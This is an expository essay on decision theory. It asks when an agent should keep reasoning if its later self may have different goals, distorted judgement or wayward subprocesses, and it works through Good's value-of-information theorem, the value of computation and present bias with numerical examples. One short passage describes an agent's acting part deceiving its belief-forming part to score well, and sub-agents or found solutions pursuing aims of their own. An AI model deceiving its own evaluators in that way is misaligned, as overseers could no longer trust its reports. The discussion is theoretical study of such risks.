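# Whether to think longer when one's future reasoning may be misaligned

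## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent that can think before it acts must also choose whether to act on its reasoning so far or keep reasoning and act later. The usual advice is to continue as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the downsides of further reasoning. This assumes that the agent will use the results well when it finishes, which it may have reason to doubt. It may expect that by then it will want something different, have worse judgment, or be under the influence of a process that its own reasoning started.

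In a simple example, an agent can choose among three acts. A safe act is worth 2. Plan A is worth 10 if a certain mathematical claim is true and −10 if it is false, and plan B is worth the reverse. The agent gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and could settle it by thinking first. We assume for now that thinking does not lower these values. If the agent acts now, each plan is worth 0 on average, so it takes the safe act and gets 2. If it thinks first and then chooses well, it gets 10.

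Suppose, though, that with probability q the self that finishes the thinking picks the losing plan. The average payoff from thinking is then 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q. At q = 0.1 that is 8, still far better than 2. At q = 0.4 it is 2, so thinking no longer has an advantage. At q = 1 the agent ends up with −10, although it knows just as much about the fact as it would at q = 0.

The *earlier self* is the agent when it decides whether to think further, and the *later self* is the same agent after that thinking. The *value of thinking* is the agent's expected utility if it thinks further minus its expected utility if it acts now, both judged by the earlier self's goals and beliefs. This value is 8 in the happy version and 8 − 20q in the doubtful one. A later self is *misaligned* if it tends to choose what the earlier self, given the same knowledge, would judge worse. The definition assumes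 the same knowledge because thinking is useful mostly when it can change the agent's mind. An agent that leaned towards plan A, did the calculation and switched to plan B has not become misaligned if B serves the earlier self's goals better.

### Expected utility

The payoffs in the example are utilities, numbers that express how much the agent wants each outcome. A gamble's *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. On the orthodox theory, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility.

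The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates where such numbers can come from. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and the chance of Cardiff rises until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's starting point and unit are conventions, so scoring Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff as 0, 3/4 and 1 describes her preferences as well as scoring them 1, 4 and 5.

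The 2 in the two-plan example has the same kind of meaning. It lies 60 per cent of the way from −10 to 10, so the agent values the safe act exactly as much as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the good outcome. Handing the decision to a later self that errs with probability q is a lottery with a 1 − q chance of the good outcome, so thinking stops being better than the safe act at q = 0.4. The later self has to be more reliable when the safe act is worth more. If the agent valued the safe act at 8, it would need a later self that picks correctly nine times in ten.

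According to the encyclopedia entry, utilities measured this way also can't be compared between people, because nothing determines how one person's unit relates to another's. The same problem seems to arise between an earlier and a later self with different goals. The definition of the value of thinking avoids it by measuring everything on the earlier self's scale. That choice of viewpoint is disputable, because a self that has reflected for longer may have better goals.

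### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

The unknown fact in the example is mathematical because computation can settle such facts without new observations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program one knows but whose output one does not. If the output depends on a coin toss that one did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and one has to look because thinking alone won't reveal how the coin landed. But suppose the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. The answer then follows from what one already knows, and one only has to derive it. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is *logical uncertainty*.

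Mathematicians routinely face logical uncertainty. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) gives the example of the rough confidence people express in famous unproved conjectures. It attributes this uncertainty to limited reasoning ability, since nothing about a conjecture is random. According to *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of artificial reasoners, most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and no satisfactory theory of it yet existed.

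Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why using the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement logically implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a reasoner who obeyed them perfectly would have to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner could never be in the position described in the two-plan example, because it would give the fact a probability of 1 or 0 from the start, take the right plan at once, and have no use for further thought. The question of whether to think longer arises only for reasoners who fall short of that ideal, as all real ones do.

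Work by Garrabrant and colleagues on logical uncertainty can support the probability of 1/2. One mark of good reasoning they list is that a reasoner with nothing better to go on should match its probabilities to the rate at which similar claims turn out true. That means about 10 per cent for "this distant digit of π is a 7" and, by the same reasoning, about half for "this distant digit is even". Their algorithm learns to assign probabilities in this way. They call it a partial solution and acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently, has guarantees that hold only in the long run, and does not choose what to think about. It therefore does not settle whether another hour of thought is worthwhile.

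Logical uncertainty also makes the worry about the later self more serious. An agent can consult a camera or a witness to learn how a coin landed, but it can only sometimes look up what follows from its own beliefs. It must mostly work that out with its own reasoning, whose soundness is in doubt.

### Thinking as an act

An agent can choose whether to think, since the benefit of thinking may or may not justify the time and computation it takes. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) distinguish the object-level decision, which act to carry out in the world, from the metalevel decision, which computations to perform first. They trace the idea of using decision theory to make the metalevel decision to Matheson in 1968. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess, and he later coined "Type II rationality" for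 agents that make the metalevel decision optimally before they act.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) sets out the modern form of the theory. The agent moves between states of belief. At each step it can run a computation, which changes its beliefs and carries a small penalty, or take a special action that ends deliberation and yields the expected utility of the best act, given its current beliefs. The paper's running example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time for only some of the simulations she would like to run.

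Two assumptions in this set-up deserve attention. Computations have no effects outside the agent's beliefs, apart from their cost, and the final choice is the best one given those beliefs. Grant both, set the cost to zero, and thinking can never have negative value; *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states the same guarantee for learning about the world. To see what the second assumption contributes, write K for whatever the thinking reveals, U(a) for the utility of act a, and E for an expectation by the earlier self's lights. The standard account values thinking at

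E[ max over a of E(U(a) | K) ],

the average, over everything the agent might learn, of what the best act would then be worth. An agent that doubts its later self should put in place of the best act the one that the later self would actually choose, d(K):

E[ E(U(d(K)) | K) ].

This quantity can equal the other but never exceed it. In the two-plan example, it is 10 − 20q and the other is 10. If q is greater than 0.4, it is lower than the 2 that the agent could have had by acting at once.

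The assumption that computation has no outside effects is harder to keep once the agent is part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and affects it only through the controller. He may gather information to work out which game he is in, but he never has to ask what his thinking does to him, and he can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than it, so she cannot model it in full, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Her thinking takes time, uses energy, and changes the parts of her world that will make her next decision. For an agent like her, Demski and Garrabrant write, the future self "is just another part of the environment".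 She has to predict it as she would predict anything else, which is difficult because it may know far more than she does.

She can seldom predict it in detail, because an agent that could list everything it would conclude after an hour's reasoning would already have done the reasoning. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), which takes Odysseus and the Sirens as its motivating example, studies decision trees that an agent has to cut short because its powers are limited. At each cut, the agent assigns a number, its subjective evaluation, in place of the consequence the full tree would have had. Chess programs do something similar when they score a position without playing it out to mate. The q in the two-plan example is a crude device of the same kind. It uses a single estimate to represent everything the earlier self cannot foresee about the later self's reasoning, and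 much depends on whether the agent has a good basis for that estimate.

### How later thinking can go wrong

The later self may have **different goals**. A diner who has decided against dessert asks for the menu anyway, to see whether anything on it merits an exception. Ten minutes later the diner knows more about the options but now wants cake, and decides with that new desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, an entry on decisions that stretch over time, notes that some patterns of preference can lead people to make a series of choices that serve their lasting concerns very badly. In the extreme case of the two-plan example, the later self wants the exact opposite of what the earlier self wants. Better information makes this later self more harmful, because it uses the fact it learns to pick the losing plan, which yields −10.

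**Distorted judgement** is faulty reasoning in pursuit of unchanged goals. Someone lying awake at three in the morning, wondering whether to leave a job, wants the same things as she did at noon, but every risk looks larger and every past slight seems to count as evidence. A later self with distorted judgement picks the wrong plan by mistake. If it knew its error rate, and that rate exceeded 40 per cent, it would discount its conclusion and take the safe act, because it still shares the earlier self's goals. The damage comes from errors it cannot detect. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an artificial version in which one part of an agent forms beliefs and another part acts, using those beliefs to track its success. If the acting part grows too capable relative to the other, it may find it easier to score well by deceiving the believing part. They concede that dividing an agent in this way is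 not very realistic.

Trouble can also come from a **subprocess**, a computation that the agent runs as part of its thinking and that comes to pursue an aim of its own. Suppose a couple looking for a flat start a spreadsheet to compare the candidates. By the third week they are viewing only flats whose landlords supply enough figures to fill the columns. They never decided to care about complete data, but the spreadsheet now determines which flats they view. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent that builds houses and sets up a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. Splitting a problem into parts may be the only efficient way to solve it, but each part has to be simpler than the whole, so it is hard to build the full goal into each part. They also warn that an agent searching a large space of possible solutions may find one that is itself searching for something, and that looks good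 to the agent for reasons unrelated to its merits.

A wayward subprocess often does harm by producing false beliefs, so it can resemble ordinary bad judgement, but the remedies differ. The sleepless worrier can check her conclusions in the morning, and careless errors tend to show up on a second look. But the agent in the two-plan example might search for an argument that settles the fact and keep whichever one it finds most convincing. A longer search will find more convincing arguments, but not necessarily sounder ones. If the search leads to plan A whether or not the fact holds, thinking is worth 0 to the agent before any deduction for the thinking itself, whereas acting now is worth 2.

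### Acting, thinking and merely stopping

An agent that doubts its later self has three options. It can *act now*, so that the later self doesn't make the decision. It can *stop thinking although the later self will act anyway*. For example, a voter who stops reading about the candidates on Tuesday still has to vote on Friday, however she has changed by then, and will have less information. Or the agent can *think and let the later self act*. Advice to "stop thinking" fails to distinguish the first two options.

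These courses have different values in the two-plan example. The later self may share the earlier self's goals or want the exact opposite. If nobody settles the fact, a later self with shared goals takes the safe act, which is certain to give the earlier self a value of 2. An opposed later self wants to avoid that outcome, so it gambles on one of the plans, which has an average value of 0.

| | Later self shares the goals | Later self has opposite goals |
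|---|---|---|
| Act now | 2 | 2 |
| Think and let the later self act | 10 | −10 |
| Stop thinking; the later self acts anyway | 2 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the later self has opposite goals. Acting now is worth 2, thinking is worth 10 − 20q, and merely stopping is worth 2 − 2q. Thinking is better than acting now if q is below 0.4, and better than merely stopping if q is below 4/9, or about 0.44. An agent that puts q at 0.42 should therefore act now if it can. If it cannot, because the vote is on Friday or the plans are not ready, it should keep thinking.

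These figures assume that the later self's goals will change whether or not the agent thinks. In that case, stopping only keeps the later self ignorant, which helps if its goals conflict with the agent's current ones and hurts if they are compatible. If thinking itself causes the change, as when reading the menu increases the diner's appetite, stopping prevents it. The later self then keeps the old goals and takes the safe act, so stopping alone is worth the full 2. Before an agent can decide whether its doubts are a reason to stop, it needs a view on whether further thought would cause the misalignment or only inform a self that would be misaligned anyway.

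## Why free thinking cannot hurt an agent that trusts its later self

Suppose an agent has no doubt that its later self will have the same goals and will reason correctly from whatever it learns. The agent then *trusts* its later self, in the sense that it would not change how the later self chooses even if it could. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that such an agent, judging by its present beliefs, can never expect to do worse by taking in free information before it acts. This holds even though true information sometimes leads people to worse choices.

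Good had predecessors. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, finds the same result in a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson and in notes that Frank Ramsey never published. Leonard Savage gave a similar argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Brian Skyrms returned to the theorem in 1990 and drew attention to how much the agent has to believe about itself.

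### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the agent will learn which of the propositions K₁, …, Kₙ is true, where exactly one of them must be. In the two-plan example there are two, "the claim is true" and "the claim is false". As before, U(a) is the utility of act a, and E is an expectation by the earlier self's lights. Good's theorem is the inequality

E[ max over a of E(U(a) | K) ] ≥ max over a of E(U(a)).

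The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. For the proof, let b be the act that looks best now and p(Kᵢ) be the agent's probability for Kᵢ.

1. max over a of E(U(a)) = E(U(b)), because b is the best act by present beliefs.
2. E(U(b)) = Σ p(Kᵢ) E(U(b) | Kᵢ), because an overall expectation is the average of the expectations in the separate cases, weighted by their probabilities.
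3. In each case, E(U(b) | Kᵢ) ≤ max over a of E(U(a) | Kᵢ), because b is one of the acts in the running.
4. So Σ p(Kᵢ) E(U(b) | Kᵢ) ≤ Σ p(Kᵢ) max over a of E(U(a) | Kᵢ), which is the left side of the theorem.

Learning is strictly better if there is some chance that the result would make another act better than b. Otherwise, the information has no value to the agent.

In the two-plan example, b is the safe act, so line 2 gives 2. In each case, one of the plans is worth 10, so line 4 gives 10, and the gain from thinking is 8.

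Pettigrew suggests we can also explain the gain by thinking of free information as adding an option. An agent that acts at once can choose A, B or the safe act. One that thinks first can also choose "A if the claim is true, B if it is false", which yields 10 for certain. It loses nothing by thinking, since it can still choose "the safe act either way". If the combined option had been available from the start, thinking would have been worth nothing.

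The theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of true information can still do harm. In one of Pettigrew's examples, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so you stay in. If you first learn that it isn't raining, going out averages 10, so you go. On a windy day you then get 6 instead of 8. But on a sunny day you get 14 instead of 8, and on a rainy day you still stay in, so learning whether it is raining gains you 4/3 on average.

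### What each step needs

Lines 1 to 4 are arithmetic on the earlier self's probabilities. We need further assumptions about the later self and its circumstances to treat the result as advice about thinking.

| Assumption | Where it enters | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning is free | Line 3: b is worth as much after learning as before | Thinking costs more than it gains |
| The same acts stay open | Line 3: b is still on the menu | The agent misses its chance |
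| The later self conditionalizes | Line 4: its expectations are the earlier self's, conditional on Kᵢ | Distorted judgement |
| The later self maximizes the same utility | Line 4: it picks the act with the highest expected U | Conflicting goals, which can make it wise to keep the later self ignorant |
| The choice to learn affects nothing else | Lines 1 and 4 use the same probabilities and payoffs | Side effects, such as harm from others who predict the agent's thinking |

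An agent *conditionalizes* when it replaces each of its old probabilities with the old probability conditional on what it has learned. After it learns K, its new probability for A is P(A and K)/P(K).

The first assumption is the easiest to relax, because one can subtract the utility lost by thinking from the utility gained. Even a small loss can have odd effects, though. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes an agent that has to guess a hidden bit from a series of unreliable signals and loses a little utility for each one it reads. After a certain number of signals, reading another would lose more than it is expected to gain, so the agent ignores the rest and relies on its first impressions. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can be offered the same signals and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops reading before the signals begin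 to favor the other answer. This looks like bias, even though neither agent has made a mistake.

The theorem also implicitly assumes that the agent learns which of several non-overlapping propositions is true. Pettigrew gives an example in which the agent hears only truths and still does worse. My handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, and you think the three equally likely. If you ask, I will answer "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can take a bet that wins 3 on teal and loses 2 otherwise. If you don't ask, you expect the bet to lose 1/3 on average, so you decline. If you ask and take my answer at face value, you give teal a probability of 1/2, and the bet seems to be worth 1/2. You will therefore accept it whatever I answer, and lose 1/3 on average.

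The remedy, which Pettigrew credits to Miriam Schoenfield, is to update on the fact that you received a given answer. If you know how I choose my answers, you know that I answer "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. You will then decline the bet after that answer and accept it after the other, for an average of 1/3. An agent can likewise *follow* a conclusion of its own reasoning, by acting as the reasoning recommends, or *treat the conclusion as evidence*, by updating on the fact that its reasoning reached it.

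The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Many people have preferences that violate this assumption, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. Suppose you hold one of 100 lottery tickets. You may prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on the last ten. You may also prefer a gamble that pays £5 million on the last ten tickets to one that pays £1 million on the last eleven. But if you learned that your ticket was among the last eleven, both choices would become a choice between a sure £1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of £5 million. Whichever you would then take conflicts with one of your earlier preferences, and in the choice where it does, you would pay not to find out whether your ticket was among the last eleven. This can happen even if you have no doubts about your later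 self's goals or arithmetic.

### Carrying the result over to computation

An agent can use the result of a calculation in a decision just as it would use a weather forecast. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of deliberation on this idea in the late 1980s. Their *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. In the two-plan example, a single calculation that settles the claim at a cost of c has a value of 8 − c.

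The theory becomes harder to apply when a calculation has many steps. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald valued each step of a game-playing program's search as if it were the last. Their program for the board game Othello beat a standard search method that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. They also showed that the assumption that each step is the last doesn't hold in general.

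A variant of the two-plan example shows why. Suppose the claim is true exactly when two lemmas are both true or both false, and the agent gives each lemma an independent probability of 1/2. Checking one lemma leaves the claim's probability at 1/2, so the first check alone gains nothing, and an agent that looks only one step ahead stops immediately. Checking both lemmas would have gained 8, minus the penalty for two checks.

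Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Whenever it favours another computation, so does the best possible rule. They also prove that if each step lowers the agent's payoff by c, the best rule takes on average no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the two-plan example, perfect information is worth 8 and each step lowers the payoff by 0.5, so the agent should expect to take at most 16 steps. A particular run may last longer, because results can cancel out and leave the agent where it began. The agent can then lose more by computing than the decision was worth, even though each step was reasonable when it took it.

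Halpern and Pass instead ask how much it is worth to learn something that makes later computation easier. In their example, a safe contains a secret number that is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. People would pay a good deal for this information, because it cuts the combinations to try from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to 2²⁰, about a million. If the agent has time for 2²⁰ attempts, its expected winnings rise from about one dollar to the full million. Yet on the standard account the information is worth nothing, because it doesn't change the probability of any value of the secret.

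To capture this, Halpern and Pass let the agent choose among algorithms, each of which leads to an act and has a cost that may depend on its running time. With M for an algorithm and U(M) for the utility of using it, costs included, the *value of computational information* is

E[ max over M of E(U(M) | K) ] − max over M of E(U(M)).

(Strictly, the definition uses the least upper bound, since there may be no best algorithm.) This value is the difference between the two sides of Good's theorem, with algorithms in place of acts, so the same proof shows that it can't be negative. The information can also be about the algorithms themselves. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) extends the idea to learning a better algorithm and to buying a more powerful computer.

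How much a better algorithm is worth depends on how well the agent can do without it. In an example from Halpern and Pass, an agent must say whether a number is prime. It gets a payoff of 10 if it is right, or it can pass and get 1. If the number is equally likely to be prime or not, and the agent knows no good test, learning a good test is worth close to 9. If the number was picked at random from those below 2⁴⁰, the test is worth little, because so few of those numbers are prime that "not prime" is nearly always right.

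Under the formula, the agent can choose a new algorithm once it has the information, and choosing takes no effort. Halpern and Pass note that this doesn't suit every case. Suppose someone offers to tell the agent a number worth 100 to it, on condition that it first factors the product of two large primes. Without help, the agent's best guess at the number is worth 1, so the formula values the conversation at 99. If the effort of factoring outweighs that gain, the offer is worth nothing. An agent that expects to spend much of its effort interpreting what it learns is in a similar position, and should count that effort before it asks.

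### Why an agent that calculates does not simply conditionalize

Extending Good's theorem from evidence to computation leaves a gap. An agent that obeyed the laws of probability would have given any theorem K a probability of 1 before proving it. Conditionalizing on K would then change nothing, because P(A and K)/P(K) equals P(A) for any A. If the agent instead gave K a probability of 1/2, it would already have broken the laws that the proof of Good's theorem assumes.

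In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz considers an agent who can go left, go right, or first calculate which of the two has the higher expected utility and then do that. Calculating ends in going left or going right. If its outcome tells the agent nothing about the state of the world, its expected utility is therefore an average of theirs, minus any utility lost by calculating, so it can't exceed the better of the two. Schwarz attributes this to the assumption that the agent is an ideal reasoner. He concludes that advice about when to calculate has to come from a theory of agents with limited powers, and that we can't assume such agents should maximize expected utility.

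Halpern and Pass close the gap by adding impossible states of the world, such as one in which a composite number is prime. The agent assigns probabilities to these states as well as to the possible ones, so it can conditionalize on a program having printed "prime" much as it would on a thermometer reading. Hay and colleagues similarly treat the result of each computation as a random quantity correlated with the utilities of the acts. In either model, the probabilities obey the usual laws over the enlarged set of states, so Good's proof applies again.

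This is a workable repair, but it leaves the agent with a prior that logic does little to constrain. Schwarz, replying to a reader who had mentioned Halpern's work, was not convinced that it addresses the central problem, and thought that the probabilities for impossible worlds needed a closer look. The agent also has to get these probabilities somehow, and *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that calculating them takes computation too, possibly a lot. If the agent first tried to work out whether that computation was worthwhile, it would face the same problem one level up, so at some point it has to start thinking without having decided that thinking is worthwhile.

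In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) judge an agent by how it learns over a long series of decisions rather than by whether it conditionalizes. They describe a choice between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under Bayesian theory, the agent should work out the digit, which is probably beyond any computer, although taking the 0.6 seems clearly reasonable. In each round, their agent picks an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and forecast its reward.

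The agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps forecasting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the forecasts by a total that grows without limit. An agent that meets both requirements learns to take the 0.6 in repeated choices of this kind, provided it can't predict the digits better than chance.

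The approach also works for a repeated version of the two-plan example, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 as the theory requires. Suppose the agent tests the hypothesis "think first, and expect at least 7". If the later self picks the wrong plan one time in ten, thinking yields 8 on average. The hypothesis then passes its tests, and the agent has to earn at least 7 per decision in the long run. If the later self is wrong half the time, thinking yields 0 on average and the agent can drop the hypothesis. The approach doesn't require assuming that the later self conditionalizes, because the agent can see the later self's mistakes in the record. However, the agent needs a long series of decisions and has to survive its failed tests. The theory offers no guidance on a single, irreversible decision.

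### Doubts about one's own learning

An agent worried about its later self may object that Good's theorem assumes too much. Every expectation in the proof comes from the earlier self, including its expectation of how it will learn. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the theorem requires the agent to be *certain* that it will conditionalize, whether or not it actually does. An agent that always conditionalizes but isn't sure of it therefore loses the guarantee, while one that is wrongly sure keeps it, though the guarantee then rests on a false belief. Skyrms had already observed that the proof needs a decision maker who knows he will act as a Bayesian.

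Neth argues that nobody should be certain that they will conditionalize tomorrow. Whether they will is an empirical matter, and a stroke could prevent it. Psychologists have found many ways that people fail to conditionalize. An agent that gave failure a probability of zero could also never raise that probability by conditionalizing, even on learning that it had taken a drug that impairs reasoning.

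Even a small doubt about one's later reasoning can make it better not to look at free evidence. In Neth's example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or not bet. She thinks there is a probability ε that, after seeing the first toss, she will commit the gambler's fallacy and expect the other side to come up. She would then take a bet that loses $0.50 on average, so seeing the first toss has a value of −ε/2 dollars. If the coin may be biased, the first toss is informative, and with the stakes Neth chooses, looking is still worthwhile as long as she puts the chance of overreacting below 1/7.

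One reply, which Simon Huttegger developed from a suggestion of Skyrms's, is to use the theorem as a test of whether a change of belief is genuine learning. As Pettigrew explains it, the agent may know only which probabilities it might end up with, and nothing about how the change comes about. The change is learning if, for every decision the agent might face, it would rather undergo the change before choosing. Taking a hallucinogenic drug fails the test. On this view, an agent that expects its reasoning to go astray is not a counterexample to the value of learning, because it does not regard that reasoning as learning.

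That answers the complaint, but the theorem is no longer reassuring, because an agent that wonders whether to think for another hour now has to find out whether the hour would count as learning, which is much the same question. Pettigrew's survey is more helpful because it gives conditions the agent can check without assuming that it will conditionalize. According to Bas van Fraassen's Weak Reflection Principle, the agent's present probabilities should be a weighted average of those it might have later. An agent violates this principle if it is 50 per cent sure of a claim now but expects to end up 90 per cent sure of it whatever the truth. There is then some choice between two options in which its present self prefers one and every possible later self prefers the other.

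Satisfying the principle isn't enough. Suppose someone is undecided about rain, but will become certain of rain if it is dry and certain of dry weather if it rains. They still satisfy the principle. The Strong Reflection Principle rules this out by requiring the earlier self, on the supposition that the later self has a given set of probabilities, to have those same probabilities. For example, supposing that the later self is 90 per cent sure of something, the earlier self must be 90 per cent sure of it too. This is sufficient for the theorem but stricter than necessary. Kevin Dorst and colleagues have found the exact condition, Total Trust, which is between the two principles in strength.

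Pettigrew also thinks that Huttegger's test is too strict. His example is Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock, which has no numerals and a single hand that points to one of the twelve hours. Looking at the clock narrows the time down to the right hour and its two neighbours, so if the hand points to 2, you learn that it points to 1, 2 or 3. This helps you bet on whether the hour is from 1 to 6 or from 7 to 12, because at least two of the three possible hours are always in the correct half. But if you bet on whether the hour is odd or even, looking makes you choose wrongly every time, because both neighbours of an odd hour are even and both neighbours of an even hour are odd. Looking fails Huttegger's test because of this second bet, yet it seems odd to deny that you learned something about the time.

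The clock example also shows that the value of looking depends on whose probabilities are used to assess the later self's choice. Suppose a bet on odd or on even pays 4 if right and −6 if wrong, and you can decline both. After looking, you give the wrong answer a probability of 2/3, so you bet on it, expecting to gain 2/3, and lose 6. Skyrms, Huttegger and Michael Nielsen define the value of information by averaging what the later selves expect from their own choices, which makes looking worth 2/3 here. Hosiasson and Good average what the choices are worth by the earlier self's probabilities, which makes looking worth −6. The two definitions agree when the agent learns which of several non-overlapping propositions is true and conditionalizes on it. Pettigrew prefers the second because of cases like this one. An agent that doubts its later self has the same reason to prefer it, since a later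 self that has gone wrong may still rate its own choice highly.

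## When the later self has different goals

Good's theorem guarantees that free information can't hurt an agent whose later self maximizes the same utility. If the later self reasons flawlessly but may have different goals, the theorem guarantees only that the later self can't expect to lose, by its own standards, from learning more. The earlier self may gain or lose, depending on how likely the goals are to differ and by how much.

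### How much misalignment an agent can tolerate

Let q be the probability that the later self is misaligned. Let G be what the earlier self gains by thinking, rather than acting now, if the later self is aligned, and let L be what it loses if the later self is misaligned. The value of thinking is (1 − q)G − qL, which is positive only if

q < G/(G + L).

In the two-plan example with an opposed later self, G is 8 and L is 12, so the threshold is again 0.4. The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L. An agent that could lose 99 times as much as it could gain should think only if it puts the chance of misalignment below 1 per cent.

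If the agent can only stop thinking, and the later self will act anyway, L is just 10 and the threshold rises to 8/18, or about 0.44.

An opposed later self does more harm the more it knows. Suppose thinking yields an answer that is right with probability a. An opposed later self picks the plan the answer counts against, which is worth 10 − 20a to the earlier self. An aligned one picks the plan the answer favours, which is worth 20a − 10, but only if that is worth more than the safe act.

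| Chance that the answer is right | Value if aligned | Value if opposed | Thinking beats merely stopping if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | −2 | never |
| 0.7 | 4 | −4 | q < 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 6 | −6 | q < 0.40 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 | q < 0.44 |

An answer that is right 60 per cent of the time doesn't help an aligned later self, which would take the safe act anyway, but it does help one with opposed goals to do damage. The agent therefore needs to be surer that its later self is aligned when its thinking is less reliable.

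Few later selves want the exact opposite of what the agent wants now. *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen 2017) models the general case, in which one decision maker ranks sources of information knowing that another, with different preferences or beliefs, will use them to choose. For a broad class of preferences over acts with monetary payoffs, Galanis (2021) proves that an agent always prefers more information if and only if its earlier and later preferences agree in a specific way. When two acts pay the same unless some event occurs, the agent must already prefer the one it would prefer after learning that the event has occurred. For example, suppose a diner would order cake if she learned that it was good. She meets the condition only if, before opening the menu, she already prefers to order it in that case.

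### Small differences in goals

Suppose someone has to decide how much to save each month without knowing the ideal amount. Their loss is the square of the difference between the ideal amount and the amount they choose. If they decide now, their best choice is the average of the amounts they think possible, and their expected loss is the variance of those amounts, σ².

Thinking would remove a share r of this variance and leave (1 − r)σ². But the later self has slightly different goals and will choose an amount that is off by b from what the earlier self would choose with the same knowledge. This adds b² to the expected loss. There is no further term, because the error that remains after thinking averages zero whatever the later self has learned. The expected loss from thinking is therefore (1 − r)σ² + b², and thinking beats acting now only if

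rσ² > b².

If the standard deviation σ is €100 and thinking removes 64 per cent of the variance, the saver can tolerate a later self that is off by up to €80. If b varies, the average of b² replaces b², so rare large departures count for more than frequent small ones. A later self that is off by €200 one time in ten, and otherwise perfect, does as much damage as one that is always off by about €63.

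If the later self will choose the amount either way, keeping it ignorant doesn't remove b. The expected loss is σ² + b² without thinking and (1 − r)σ² + b² with thinking, so thinking helps however large b is. An agent can disagree strongly with its later self and still want it to be well informed, as long as the disagreement isn't about how to respond to the information.

The later self may respond to what it learns in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. Suppose both selves would choose the current best estimate without thinking, but after thinking the later self moves its choice k times as far as the earlier self would want. The expected loss after thinking is σ² + (k² − 2k)rσ². This is below σ², the expected loss without thinking, whenever k is between 0 and 2, so thinking helps even if the later self reacts half as strongly as it should, or 50% more strongly. Thinking hurts if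 the later self moves in the wrong direction or more than twice as far as it should.

These results depend on a choice that can vary by degrees. When the later self can only act or not act, a small piece of information can reverse its decision.

### A later self that gives in to temptation

Economists have mostly studied conflicts between earlier and later selves through *present bias*. A person with present bias gives full weight to what happens today and multiplies the value of everything later by a number β less than 1. When they consider smoking a cigarette tomorrow, they multiply both the pleasure and the later harm by β, so the ratio between the two stays the same. When tomorrow comes, they multiply only the harm by β. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a person as wanting to cheat today and abstain from tomorrow on, and wanting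 the same the next day.

Suppose β is 1/2, and consuming something tomorrow will give a pleasure of 1 and, with probability θ, a later harm of 3. The later self applies β only to the harm, so it values consuming at 1 − 1.5θ and consumes if θ is below 2/3. The earlier self applies β to both the pleasure and the harm, so it values consuming at β(1 − 3θ) and wants the later self to consume only if θ is below 1/3. If θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the later self consumes against the earlier self's wishes.

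| Probability of harm, θ | What the later self does | Value to the earlier self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consumes | 1 |
| 0.2 | Consumes | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Consumes | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | Consumes | −0.8 |
| 0.7 | Abstains | 0 |
| 0.9 | Abstains | 0 |

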